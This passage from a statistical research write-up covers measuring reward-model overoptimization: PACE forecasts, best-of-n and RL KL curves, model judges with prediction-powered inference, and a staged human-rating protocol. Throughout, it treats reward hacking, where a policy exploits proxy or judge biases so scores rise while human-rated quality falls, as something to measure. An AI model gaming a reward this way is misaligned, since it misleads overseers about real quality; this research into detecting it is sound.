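Shared errors can also look like overoptimization. Suppose that, by chance, raters reject the top-ranked answer on five more of the 100 prompts than they typically would. The best-of-64 estimate drops by 5 points, or one standard error. The top-ranked answer has a weight of 1/2 in best-of-32, 1/4 in best-of-16 and 1/8 in best-of-8, so those estimates drop by 2.5, 1.25 and 0.6 points. The five extra rejections therefore produce a smooth decline that steepens as n grows.

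*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem for a related curve, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Ordinary regression assumes that the points are independent and equally noisy, but estimates at different k are neither. For a single task, the estimate at one k determines all the others. The paper therefore fits its model to the counts of successes and attempts rather than to points on the curve.

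A researcher fitting an overoptimization curve has to take the covariance between points into account. If judgments are independent and win rates are near 50%, the covariance between the estimates at n and m from P prompts is

(0.25/P) × the sum over ranks of wᵢ(n) × wᵢ(m),

where wᵢ(n) is the weight of rank i at that n. Generalized least squares, a form of regression that accepts correlated points, can use this directly. Resampling whole prompts and recalculating the entire curve each time gives the covariance without assuming independence. Refitting the formula to each resample also gives an interval for the peak's location directly. That interval is unreliable if the data can't rule out a straight line, and Fieller's theorem is the safer choice then. Adding more values of n makes the plot look better without adding information.

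### PACE: forecasting the curve from repeated ratings

Choi and colleagues use reweighting to forecast the start of the curve before anyone optimizes a model. Their method, PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion), needs a set of items, such as summaries, that each have a proxy score and at least two human ratings.

PACE represents optimization as an exponential tilt, which multiplies each item's weight by a factor proportional to exp(t·r), where r is the item's proxy score and t is the optimization strength. At t = 0 all items count equally, and as t grows, the weight shifts to items with high scores. Among all reweightings with the same KL divergence, the tilt achieves the highest average proxy score, so it represents an ideal optimizer.

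The forecast follows from two approximations for small t. Average human-rated quality rises by about t times the covariance between quality and the proxy score, plus a smaller term in t². The KL divergence K is about t²σ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy scores, so t is about √(2K)/σ. Substituting for t, and keeping the next term in each approximation, gives

gain ≈ A√K + BK.

Let Z be an item's proxy score in standard deviations above the mean, and let J be its human-rated quality minus the average quality. Then, with E[·] for the average over items,

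A = √2 · E[JZ]

B = E[JZ²] − (2/3) · E[JZ] · E[Z³].

A measures how well the proxy agrees with people. B has two parts. The first is negative when items with extreme proxy scores, high or low, are worse than average. The second corrects for skewed proxy scores. When the scores have a long upper tail, the same tilt uses more KL, so a given amount of KL produces less optimization. When Choi and colleagues used GPT-4o's ratings of summary coherence as the proxy, the two parts were −0.153 and +0.080, and B was −0.073.

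The repeated ratings keep a rater's errors out of the estimate of quality. If one rating served as both proxy and gold, the proxy would appear to be right even when the rater had scored an item too high by mistake. Choi and colleagues instead use one rater's score as the proxy and the average of the other raters' scores as the gold reward, then repeat this with each rater in turn. When the proxy is a model, all the human ratings can go into the gold reward.

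They tested the forecasts on three collections of human ratings, covering summaries, translations and short stories. The summary collection, SummEval, has 1,600 summaries, each rated by five crowd workers and three experts on four qualities. For each combination of proxy and gold reward, they computed A and B from a random 30% of the items and used them to predict the gain on the other 70%, repeating the split 50 times. They compared each prediction with the actual gain, which they calculated by reweighting the held-out items.

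The table shows the average gain at K = 0.10 nats, the largest K in the main test, and the average error of each forecast. Each column uses its own rating scale, so errors are comparable only within a column.

| | Summaries, one rater as proxy | Summaries, GPT-4o as proxy | Translations | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations tested | 32 | 4 | 141 | 10 |
| Average gain | 0.215 | 0.068 | 0.852 | 0.333 |
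| Error using A and B | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.085 | 0.015 |
| Error using A alone | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.130 | 0.016 |
| Error using rater reliability | 0.088 | 0.151 | 0.623 | 0.021 |

The full forecast's errors are between 4% and 17% of the gain. The last row is a baseline that uses how much of the variation in proxy scores matches the variation in human-rated quality, but ignores whether the two rise and fall together. Its error for GPT-4o was more than twice the gain. Forecasting from the average quality of items in each band of proxy scores was also less accurate than PACE on every dataset. More flexible methods did about as well.

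B typically makes up only 1% to 13% of the predicted gain at 0.10 nats, although including it cuts the error by 8% to 44%. Noise easily hides such a small term. When Choi and colleagues added random errors to the SummEval ratings, including B stopped helping once the errors reached half a standard deviation of the crowd workers' ratings or a full standard deviation of the experts' ratings. A few extreme proxy scores can do more damage. When the researchers gave 1% of the stories extremely high proxy scores, the estimates of B had almost no relation to the original ones.

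Rating 300 items twice takes 600 ratings, fewer than the 1,050 judgments needed to detect a single 5-point margin, and those ratings work for any proxy that scores the same items. But PACE requires scores for individual items, and Choi and colleagues leave pairwise preferences to future work. The study designs costed earlier collect pairwise preferences, so to use PACE a researcher would have to gather a different kind of data or add a model that converts choices into scores.

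The test is also easier than a real forecast in two ways. The calibration and evaluation items can share prompts and come from the same systems, so the test shows little about new prompts. The main experiments also tilt the whole collection at once, which can shift weight towards prompts that have good answers. A deployed model has to answer whatever prompts users send, so it can't gain quality this way.

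### What happened when a model was optimized

Choi and colleagues also compared the forecast with a 3-billion-parameter model they had trained on 968 pairs of answers. Each pair contained the best and worst of eight answers according to one reward model. They used DPO, which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. A different reward model, not used in training, supplied the gold reward.

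They computed A and B from 32 answers to each of 99 prompts, then measured the gain on 200 other prompts at ten checkpoints, each from a separate training run. The average gain was 0.021, half of the 0.042 that an ideal tilt with the same KL divergence would have gained. The forecast averaged about 0.038, so the measured gain was 55% of the forecast.

Including B made the forecast slightly more accurate than using A alone, but partly for the wrong reason. Both forecasts were too low for the ideal tilt, but training produced a smaller gain than the ideal tilt, and a negative B lowered the forecast towards that gain. Fourteen of the 46 methods that Choi and colleagues compared had a smaller error than PACE. No human rated any of these answers. The researchers reweighted 32 fixed answers per prompt by how much more or less likely training had made them, rather than generating new answers from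 the trained models.

Some shortfall is expected because all of the tilt's KL divergence goes toward raising the proxy score, and not all of real training's does. A developer could treat the PACE forecast as an optimistic estimate for gentle optimization, but one small experiment can't establish how much to lower it.

### How far the forecast reaches

Choi and colleagues use d for the KL divergence itself, while Gao and colleagues use it for the square root. The limit "d ≤ 0.10" in PACE therefore means a KL divergence of at most 0.10 nats, which is d ≤ 0.32 in Gao and colleagues' notation.

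This limit allows very little optimization. If proxy scores are normally distributed, a tilt of 0.10 nats gives an item one standard deviation above the mean about 1.6 times the weight of an average item. By the analytic formula, best-of-2 already reaches 0.19 nats and best-of-8 reaches 1.2. Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n formula up to 10 nats.

Extrapolating from the first 0.10 nats to the peak gives implausible results. The fitted curve peaks at K = (A/2B)². For the consistency of SummEval summaries, the average coefficients put the peak at about 0.6 nats with expert raters and about 58 nats with crowd workers. Neither is possible in this collection of 1,600 items. Putting all the weight on one item reaches only 7.4 nats. With expert scores, no tilt can exceed 0.16 nats because most items share the top score. Choi and colleagues do not make this extrapolation.

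To convert best-of-n to KL divergence, a researcher can calculate the exact probability that each item wins among n random draws, with ties broken at random. This needs only the proxy scores, so it can be done before collecting any ratings. One analysis covered 191 combinations of proxy and gold reward and 11 values of n from 2 to 64. Of the 2,101 points, four had a KL divergence within 0.10 nats. All four were best-of-2 with an expert's rating as the proxy, on data where 85% to 89% of the summaries had the top score. At those points the forecast was 0.020 too high on average, against an actual gain of 0.249.

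Ties also affect the horizontal axis. With a human rater's whole-number scores as the proxy, best-of-64 on SummEval typically had a KL divergence of 1.27 nats, compared with 3.17 from the analytic formula. With a proxy that almost never produced ties, the exact calculation matched the formula. If a reward model gives many answers the same score, the formula will place the most optimized models too far to the right, so the study should use the exact calculation.

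Best-of-n and the tilt in PACE can produce different gains at the same KL divergence, because best-of-n weights an answer by its rank among the proxy scores and the tilt weights it by the score itself. If one answer scores far above the runner-up, the tilt gives it far more weight, while its best-of-n weight reflects only that it is one rank higher.

A researcher can stay within the limit by mixing best-of-n answers with unselected ones. Choi and colleagues tested such mixtures with best-of-8. Including B improved the forecast on the summaries and translations but worsened it on the stories. A study of mixed answers could check the initial slope of the curve cheaply, but it would provide no data on the decline.

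### Why best-of-n results may not carry over to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can train a model to produce answers that the starting model would almost never write. Labels on the starting model's answers don't measure the quality of these new answers. For instance, in the summarization runs that drifted to 50 and 85 nats, the models began to run words together, and a pool of ordinary summaries would contain few examples of this.

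In principle, a researcher could reweight the pool by how much more likely each answer has become. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that, in a fairly general setting, accurate reweighting takes a sample of about e^K, where K is the KL divergence between the two distributions. For best-of-64 this is about 24 answers. The three reinforcement-learning models in the summarization data of Stiennon and colleagues had KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, which correspond to about 45, 12,000 and 180 million answers. Human raters could label only the smallest of these three samples, and 45 answers is the minimum for reweighting to work. A precise win rate would need many more.

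KL distances on the best-of-n and reinforcement learning curves can't be compared directly either. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the model produced by the step before, and Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty the divergence grows approximately with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence is unrelated to reward, because a model can change its wording in ways that increase the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward model's scores.

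Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike when the horizontal axis shows the proxy reward instead of KL divergence. Early in training, though, reinforcement learning needed a larger increase in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and it later peaked at a higher gold reward. A reinforcement-learning forecast based on a best-of-n curve measured with human raters would therefore be too optimistic at the start and underestimate the peak. These comparisons also used synthetic gold, so a researcher making such a forecast would need human judgments of at least a few reinforcement-learning models.

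## Can model judges stretch a small human sample?

Labels on the starting model's answers provide little information about the answers that strong optimization favors. A language model acting as judge can compare any two answers, including those of a heavily optimized model, and each verdict costs far less than a person's. But its verdicts differ systematically from people's, and a larger sample doesn't remove that difference. In prediction-powered inference, the judge compares every pair of answers, people compare a random subset, and the human verdicts correct the judge's average error.

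### How the correction works

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how often people prefer an optimized model's answers to the starting model's. A model judge compares the two models' answers to 10,000 prompts and picks the optimized model's answer 70% of the time. On another 1,000 prompts, drawn at random from the same source, people prefer the optimized model's answer 64% of the time and the judge picks it 71% of the time. The judge's rate is 7 points too high on these prompts, so the researcher subtracts 7 points from 70% and estimates a human win rate of 63%.

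Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced the method in this form. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ that controls how much the judge counts:

estimate = h + λ(m_N − m_n)

Here h is the win rate according to human raters on the n prompts that people rated, m_n is the win rate according to the model judge on the same prompts, and m_N is the judge's figure for the N other prompts. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. In the example, λ = 0.37 gives 64 + 0.37 × (70 − 71), or 63.6%.

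The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however bad the judge is. Both m_N and m_n average the judge's verdicts over random samples drawn from the same prompts and answers, so they have the same expected value and the bracket averages zero. But if the judge favors the optimized model more often on the human sample than elsewhere, that sample probably contains prompts on which the model does unusually well, and the bracket adjusts for this.

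The argument assumes that the researcher has not trained the judge on the same human labels, and that both sets of prompts and answers come from the same distribution. The second assumption is hard to meet when measuring an overoptimization curve.

### The largest possible saving

Assume that judge verdicts are free and N is unlimited. The variance of the estimate is then

(σ_h² + λ²σ_m² − 2λC)/n,

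where σ_h² and σ_m² are the variances of one human verdict and one judge verdict, and C is their covariance. The best weight is λ = C/σ_m². Substituting it leaves σ_h²(1 − ρ²)/n, where ρ is the correlation between judge and human. The human sample can therefore shrink by a fraction ρ² at the same precision. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into sample-size formulas and note that, for an average, no other unbiased use of the same predictions can do better in large samples.

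When a judge and a human choose between two answers and each picks the optimized model about half the time, the correlation ρ between their verdicts is 2A − 1, where A is the rate at which they agree. Both pick the optimized model in a share A/2 of pairs, so their verdicts have covariance A/2 − 1/4. Dividing by the variance of each verdict, 1/4, gives this formula, which also applies to two human raters.

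In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) had GPT-5.2 judge 39,716 Chatbot Arena comparisons in which the human voter had picked a winner. Its pick matched the voter's 68.3% of the time, so ρ is 0.37 and the saving in human ratings is about 13%.

| Agreement with a human rater | Correlation | Saving | Human judgments to detect a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 4% | 1,010 |
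| 68.3% | 0.37 | 13% | 910 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 25% | 790 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 36% | 670 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 49% | 540 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 64% | 380 |

To halve the human sample, a model judge must agree with human raters about 85% of the time, and on some tasks no judge can because people disagree too much with each other. Even a judge that knew exactly what share of raters would prefer each answer couldn't predict which rater would label a given pair. The largest possible saving in human labels equals the correlation between two raters who see the same pair. In the summarization data of Stiennon and colleagues, raters agree 72% of the time, which gives a correlation of 0.44, so even the best judge could save at most 44% of the labels.

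The weight matters a lot for a judge at GPT-5.2's level. With λ = 1, as in the original method, the variance of one corrected verdict is the disagreement rate, 0.317, compared with 0.25 for a human verdict alone. The original method would therefore need about 1,330 human judgments, compared with 1,050 without the judge. Without the weight, a yes-or-no judge helps only if it agrees with people more than 75% of the time.

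With a limited pool, the saving is ρ² multiplied by N/(n + N), so ten judge-only prompts for each human judgment give 91% of the maximum saving. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that the gains level off at a ratio of about 10 to 20. The 910 judgments in the table would therefore need at least 9,100 additional prompts, and a best-of-64 point would need 64 answers to each.

### When agreement overstates the saving

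The 2A − 1 rule fails when one model wins most comparisons. Xu and Sun also estimated the win rate of GPT-4-1106-Preview, which won 76% of its 5,360 comparisons. GPT-5.2 agreed with voters on 72% of them, which under the rule suggests a saving of 19%. But the correlation was only 0.18, so the saving could be at most about 3%. A judge that always picked GPT-4-1106-Preview would have agreed with voters 76% of the time and saved nothing.

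The worked curve stays close enough to 50% to avoid most of this problem. If the judge is equally accurate whichever answer the rater prefers, a judge with 68.3% accuracy still reduces the number of human labels needed at the 65% peak by about 12%.

To get more from the judge, Xu and Sun trained a classifier on the text of the prompts and answers to predict where GPT-5.2 and the voter would agree. They then used the judge's verdicts only on those comparisons. The estimate stays unbiased if the same filter applies to the human-labeled and judge-only comparisons. With 100 to 500 human labels, the filter reduced the error in every setting, while the ordinary weighted method barely improved on human labels alone.

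A poorly chosen judge can have almost no correlation with human raters. For example, if the proxy reward model judges its own best-of-64 answers, it picks the selected answer over a newly sampled one about 98.5% of the time, so its verdicts hardly vary. At a human win rate of 65%, using this judge could save at most 3% of the human judgments.

### Savings in published studies

Agreement rates between model and human judges differ widely between sets of prompts. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* compared GPT-4o-mini with one human on 500 pairs and found a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77, which would mean a saving of about 59% for balanced choices. In *Towards Spec Learning* (2026), GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 each matched the human label on 65% of pairs from one dataset and 75% from another, for savings of 9% and 25%. Each of those agreement rates comes from 40 pairs, so its standard error is about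 7 points. Pairs with one clearly better answer are easier for both humans and models to judge, and comparisons between neighboring points on an overoptimization curve will include fewer of them.

Chen and colleagues tested their formulas on three medical and biological datasets, planning for 80% power:

| Quantity | Squared correlation | Labels without predictions | Labels with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
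| Difference in cell-type shares, weak predictor | 0.14 | 785 | 740 |
| Difference in cell-type shares, strong predictors | 0.97 to 0.98 | 785 | 306 to 325 |
| Average blood pressure | 0.22 to 0.26 | 187 | 142 to 149 |
| Share of skin images showing melanoma | below 0.05 | 1,334 | 1,296 to 1,310 |

The weak cell-type predictor is about as informative as GPT-5.2 on Arena, but it saved 6% instead of 14% because the pool held only 500 unlabeled cells. The best melanoma model separated cancerous from harmless images fairly well, but the correlation stayed low because only 1.8% of images showed a melanoma.

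In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) studied machine translation, where automatic metrics score each translation separately. They used six datasets with 11 to 17 translation systems each. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 20 to 200 human-scored inputs and 800 others. Combining human and metric scores detected differences between systems more often than using human scores alone. Intervals from one language-model metric without any human correction contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

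They rank metrics by the share of human labels each would save, which is the squared correlation between human and metric score differences, averaged over pairs of systems. This ranking differed substantially from those given by existing system-level measures of metric quality. A researcher choosing a judge for an overoptimization study should therefore calculate the correlation on a pilot sample of the study's own comparisons rather than rely on a leaderboard of judges. Very small pilots are risky because the usual test gave too many false positives at small sample sizes in their simulations.

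Larger savings are possible if researchers concentrate human labels on items the judge is likely to get wrong. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the cheapest such policy. The chance of requesting an expensive label rises with the judge's expected error on that item, and dividing each correction to the judge's score by that chance keeps the estimate unbiased. When estimating GPT-4's win rate against Claude 2.1, the policy reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the usual budget.

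However, the expensive rater in that experiment was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a smaller model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. Two models of this kind agree far more predictably than a model and a person do. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, the method still beat human labels alone, but having people label the uncertain items added little over having them label items chosen at random.

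Websites such as Arena choose which models to compare based on earlier votes, which complicates the analysis. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) handle this by dividing each vote's contribution by the probability of choosing that pair of models and giving the judge a separate weight for each pair. In synthetic experiments, their method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% at the same precision. They also prove that some human comparisons must still be sampled at random unless the judge is perfect. The same correction would suit a two-stage overoptimization study.

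### Judge errors that change along the curve

All these savings assume that people label a random sample of the answers under study. The judge's errors can change as optimization proceeds, so a correction measured once, on a lightly optimized model, may not hold for the whole curve, though it would be far cheaper. If the judge shares some of the reward model's biases, as a synthetic gold model can, a policy that learns to exploit them will also get inflated scores from the judge, even though the policy was never trained against the judge.

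*ProactBench* (2026) shows how much results can depend on the judge. On one of the benchmark's measures, GPT-5.5 led the second-best model by 25.5 points when GPT-5.4 was the judge. The lead fell to 8.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge and to 5.0 with Kimi K2.6. Using a judge from a different family than the reward model is a sensible precaution, though the two may still share some biases.

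Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the effect of applying one model's correction to another. Judges marked two models' answers to biology questions as right or wrong, and Fiedler checked their marks against the answer key. He scored the judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. One judge, Mistral Large, scored 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's.

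Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than the other model, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. Correcting each model with its own error rates correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. On mathematics questions, the judge's scores for the two models were nearly tied and did not differ significantly, but the shared correction produced a significant 8.9-point deficit.

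A shared correction divides the measured difference by the judge's score. This restores real differences that an imperfect judge shrinks, but it also magnifies any change in the judge's bias. A judge that agrees with people 68.3% of the time has a score of 0.37, so the correction multiplies any change in its bias by 1/0.37, or about 2.7.

This example uses the best-of-n form of the worked curve and assumes that such a judge's bias towards optimized answers grows with the square of the distance, reaching 4 points at twice the peak distance. It also assumes that the researcher measures the judge's errors perfectly at the first model and applies the same correction to the others.

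| Distance | Human win rate | Judge's win rate | After the first model's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4d* | 59.6% | 53.7% | 59.6% |
| 0.8d* | 64.4% | 55.9% | 65.7% |
| 1.2d* | 64.4% | 56.7% | 67.9% |
| 1.6d* | 59.6% | 56.1% | 66.1% |
| 2d* | 50% | 54.0% | 60.5% |

The corrected curve peaks at 1.22d* and then falls by about 7 points instead of 15. As with rater drift, the best-of-n form still fits almost exactly, so detecting the error requires human ratings of the last model. About 240 judgments are enough to detect the 10.5-point error there, but detecting the 3.5-point error at 1.2d* takes about 2,200, more than twice as many as measuring that model directly.

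The safe design gives each model its own human labels and its own λ. The judge's bias can then vary freely along the curve without biasing any estimate, but there is no saving from sharing. If each of five models needs the precision of 1,050 human judgments against the starting model, the totals are:

| Design | Human judgments | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 5,250 | – |
| Judge agrees with people 68.3% of the time at every model | 4,550 | 13% |
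| Agreement falls steadily from 68% at the first model to 56% at the last | 4,900 | 7% |
| Judge agrees 85% of the time at every model | 2,700 | 49% |

In the third row, the judge saves about 135 human judgments at the first model but only about 15 at the last. It gives little help at the most optimized models, where human judgments matter most for showing a decline.

The second design saves 700 judgments, worth about $17,000 with specialists but only about $1,000 with general raters. The researchers' time costs the same either way. Ten judge-only comparisons for each human one add up to about 50,000 judge verdicts, including those on the shared prompts. At an assumed cent each, the verdicts would cost $500, half the saving with general raters, and generating the extra answers would add to that. The 9,500-judgment test between the two formulas would still take about 8,200 human judgments,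 even if the judge were as accurate at twice the peak distance as it is near the start.

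## Which study could test the synthetic formulas affordably?

A model judge saves too few human judgments to make all the tests cheap, so an affordable study has to ask people fewer questions. The protocol below takes its predictions from a synthetic gold model, which scores answers at almost no cost, and uses people only to check those predictions at three distances. It needs at most about 4,100 judgments, costing about $10,000 with general raters or $104,000 with specialists. The study would test whether the synthetic curve alone could have predicted what people prefer, but it would not trace the human curve.

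The protocol uses reinforcement learning because a training run can go far past the peak, while best-of-n can do so only with proxies that peak by about n = 8. The predictions therefore come from the logarithmic form, which is the formula for reinforcement learning.

### Before any rating

The 64,832 public comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues are enough to start with. The researcher trains the gold model on half of them and two proxy reward models, one small and one large, on the other half. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on the gold model's labels. Training the proxies on human choices instead is closer to what developers do, and it keeps the gold model's mistakes out of them.

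The researcher then runs reinforcement learning four times against each proxy, with different seeds and no KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had no measurable effect on the gold score at a given KL divergence and acted much like stopping the run early. One long run can therefore supply every point on a curve, although they saw signs that the penalty's effect depends on the training settings. Without a penalty, distance grows roughly in proportion to training steps, so reaching three times the peak distance takes about three times as long.

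*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides a workable measurement schedule. It trained models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, measured the KL divergence every 50 optimization steps, and used a gold reward model to judge win rates. Saving a checkpoint that often is useful early in the run, because most of the loosely constrained models that Rafailov and colleagues trained did best within the first quarter of the data. Small models also reduce computing costs. Eight runs as long as the 320 GPU-days that Stiennon and colleagues spent on their 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer would cost about $123,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, more than the specialists would cost.

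Next, the gold model and the proxy score answers from every checkpoint to the same held-out prompts. The four runs will reach a given KL divergence at different steps, so the researcher can follow *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which interpolated each run's gold scores to a common grid of KL values and then bootstrapped intervals across the runs. The researcher then fits the logarithmic form to the averaged gold scores, finds the distance d* at which the fitted curve peaks, and picks each run's saved checkpoints nearest to d*, 2d* and 2.7d*. The formula predicts that the whole gain is gone at 2.7d*.

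The gold scores still have to be converted to win rates. For each prompt, the researcher multiplies the difference between two answers' gold scores by a scale factor and converts the result to a probability with the S-shaped link, then averages the probabilities over prompts. The scale factor comes from existing human comparisons that were not used to train the gold model or the proxies, so it needs no new judgments.

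Finally, the researcher publishes a dated plan with the fitted coefficients, the chosen checkpoints, the predicted win rates, the batch sizes, the tolerances, and the rule for excluding careless raters.

### The three stages

On the worked curve, the plan would contain these numbers. All three stages collect judgments in up to three equal batches.

| Stage | What raters compare | Prediction | Tolerance | Judgments per batch | Maximum |
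|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | The checkpoint at d* with the one at 2.7d* | d* wins 65% | ±7.5 points | 160 | 480 |
| Two | The checkpoint at 2d* with the starting model | 2d* wins 59.2% | ±4.6 points | 430 | 1,290 |
| Three | d* with 2.7d*, for each of the two proxies | The decline is 13.8 points smaller with the larger proxy | ±6.9 points | 760 | 2,280 |

Each judgment uses a new prompt, and the four runs contribute equally. Raters see the comparisons within a stage in random order so that drift does not favor one checkpoint.

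Stage one tests whether people see a decline. If the prediction is right, the first batch has a 93% chance of confirming it, which ends the stage. Confirmation would only weakly support the formula, because a model at 2.7d* has 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak model and its text may have visibly broken down. If the margin stays within 7.5 points of zero after 480 judgments, people see less than half of the predicted decline. In that case, either the human curve is flatter or peaks later than the synthetic one, or the raters are missing errors. The expert panel described below helps to separate these explanations. A clear win for the model at 2.7d* would point more strongly to the same two explanations.

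Stage two tests the predicted win rate of 59.2%. It stops early if the observed rate differs significantly from that figure. If the true rate is 50%, as the quadratic form predicts, the chance of detecting the difference in the first batch is 93%. If quality never falls and the true rate is still 65%, the chance of detecting the difference over all three batches is about 97%. The prediction passes if, after the last batch, the 90% interval lies entirely between 54.6% and 63.8%, which excludes both a complete loss of the gain and no loss at all. If neither happens, the researcher reports the estimate without a verdict.

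Differences between training runs could make this test unreliable. If win rates at a given distance vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the gold model's scores don't reflect that variation, the chance of confirming a correct prediction drops from 90% to between 50% and 60%. Rating the same runs that supplied the synthetic scores reduces this problem, because a run that turned out badly by chance will usually get a low score from the gold model too.

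Stage three needs two proxies whose sizes differ a lot. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the size of a reward model raised its accuracy on human comparisons by about 1.8 points, so a sixteenfold difference in size should raise accuracy by about 7 points. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss resist optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. If the larger proxy does not have the lower validation loss, the researcher should replace it before paying for ratings.

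The raters compare the same two distances for both proxies. For example, suppose the small proxy's peak is at 9 nats and the larger proxy has the same α but a 20% lower β. Between the small proxy's d* and 2.7d*, the model loses 15 points with the small proxy and only about 1 point with the larger one, whose peak is at 1.7d*. If β is only 10% lower, the difference between these losses shrinks from 13.8 to 6.9 points, and the sample has to be four times as large to detect it.

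A smaller decline could also mean that the larger proxy's curve peaks in the same place but is lower throughout. In that case, both models would have lost their whole gain at 2.7d* and would tie in a direct comparison. If the peak moves as predicted, the larger proxy's model would lead by 17 points, which would take about 90 more judgments to detect. Confirming the direction of the shift would not show whether β changes smoothly with size.

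### Why three distances are enough

A denser grid of checkpoints would be less informative. Spreading the 480 judgments of stage one over eight pairs of neighboring checkpoints would give each win rate a standard error of 6.5 points, too large to reliably detect the few-point differences between neighbors.

Design theory supports the sparse choice for both of the usual goals. For telling two formulas apart, the standard rule is to place points where the best-fitting rival differs most from the true curve. *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models* (2012) credits this rule to Atkinson and Fedorov. To choose between a flat and a quadratic dose response, *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) used a version that depends less on prior guesses. In a small simulation, such designs increased the power of the usual test.

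*A New Characterization of Elfving's Method for High Dimensional Computation* (2011) works out a similar example, in which the log odds of a yes-or-no outcome are quadratic in dose. The best design for estimating the turning point used three doses, one at the end of the range and two inside it.

Dette and Titoff showed that, when one linear model contains the other, the designs that best distinguish them usually have too few points to estimate every parameter of the larger model. This limit is acceptable here because the protocol checks a curve that the synthetic scores have already fixed. The unrated checkpoints remain on disk, so a later study can rate them to fill in the curve.

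If the peak predicted by the synthetic formulas is far off, using the first human ratings to choose later checkpoints would be more efficient. But Flournoy and colleagues proved that the usual standard-error formula no longer holds when a small first stage determines the design of the second. Fixing all the checkpoints before rating begins avoids this problem.

### Making a null result informative

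An ordinary test can't support the claim that two models are equally good. Lee stresses that a non-significant result under a typical budget usually reflects the budget. An equivalence test instead assumes that the difference is at least as large as a stated tolerance, and it supports equivalence only if that assumption can be rejected in both directions. In practice, the 90% interval for the difference must lie entirely inside the tolerance.

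For 90% power when the true difference is zero, one win rate needs about

n ≈ 2.71/tolerance²

judgments. The formula is almost the same as the 2.63 rule, but the tolerance has to be smaller than the effect that the study hopes to rule out. The protocol sets it at half of that effect, which makes each stage about four times as large as a plain test for a difference. Detecting the 15-point decline takes 117 judgments, and showing that any decline is below 7.5 points takes 480.

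Running both tests on the same data doesn't raise the false-positive rate, because at most one of them can give a false positive. One can do so only if the true difference is exactly zero, and the other only if it is at least as large as the tolerance.

### Stopping early

Checking the results after each of three batches against the ordinary threshold of 1.96 standard errors would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 11%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends Pocock's method, a correction from clinical trials that requires the researcher to fix the number of checks in advance and uses one stricter threshold at all of them. For three checks, the threshold is 2.29 standard errors. Compared with a study without interim checks, a plain test for a difference then needs a maximum sample 15% larger for the same power, but its average sample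 is 28% smaller when the effect is as large as planned.

Arviv and colleagues tested their method on a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models and cut evaluation cost by 80% when an interval of plus or minus 2.5 points was precise enough. A human study is unlikely to save as much, because benchmarks often contain far more questions than a given decision needs. An interval that narrow takes about 1,540 human judgments. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of cheaper evaluation methods, adds that comparisons between close models may need almost the full set of questions. In stage two, a correct prediction always takes all three batches, because only the last one can confirm it.

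If judgments arrive one at a time, the researcher may prefer a test that allows stopping at any moment. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, built one for deciding whether an update raised a model's accuracy, lowered it, or left it unchanged within a tolerance. To apply it to stage one, the researcher starts with a wealth of 1 and bets 30% of the current wealth on each judgment that the rater will prefer the model at d*. A correct bet multiplies the wealth by 1.3 and a wrong one by 0.7. If raters have no preference, the bets are fair and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 40 is at most one in 40, so reaching 40 is equivalent to rejecting in a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, however often the researcher checks.

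If the model at d* wins 65% of judgments, the wealth reaches 40 after about 85 judgments on average and has a 90% chance of reaching it within 160. If that prediction is too optimistic and the true win rate is 57.5%, the wealth does not grow with a 30% stake, but it reaches 40 after about 370 judgments with a 20% stake. At 65%, the wealth grows only 12% more slowly with the smaller stake. Zhou and colleagues avoid choosing a single stake by averaging the wealth over many stakes.

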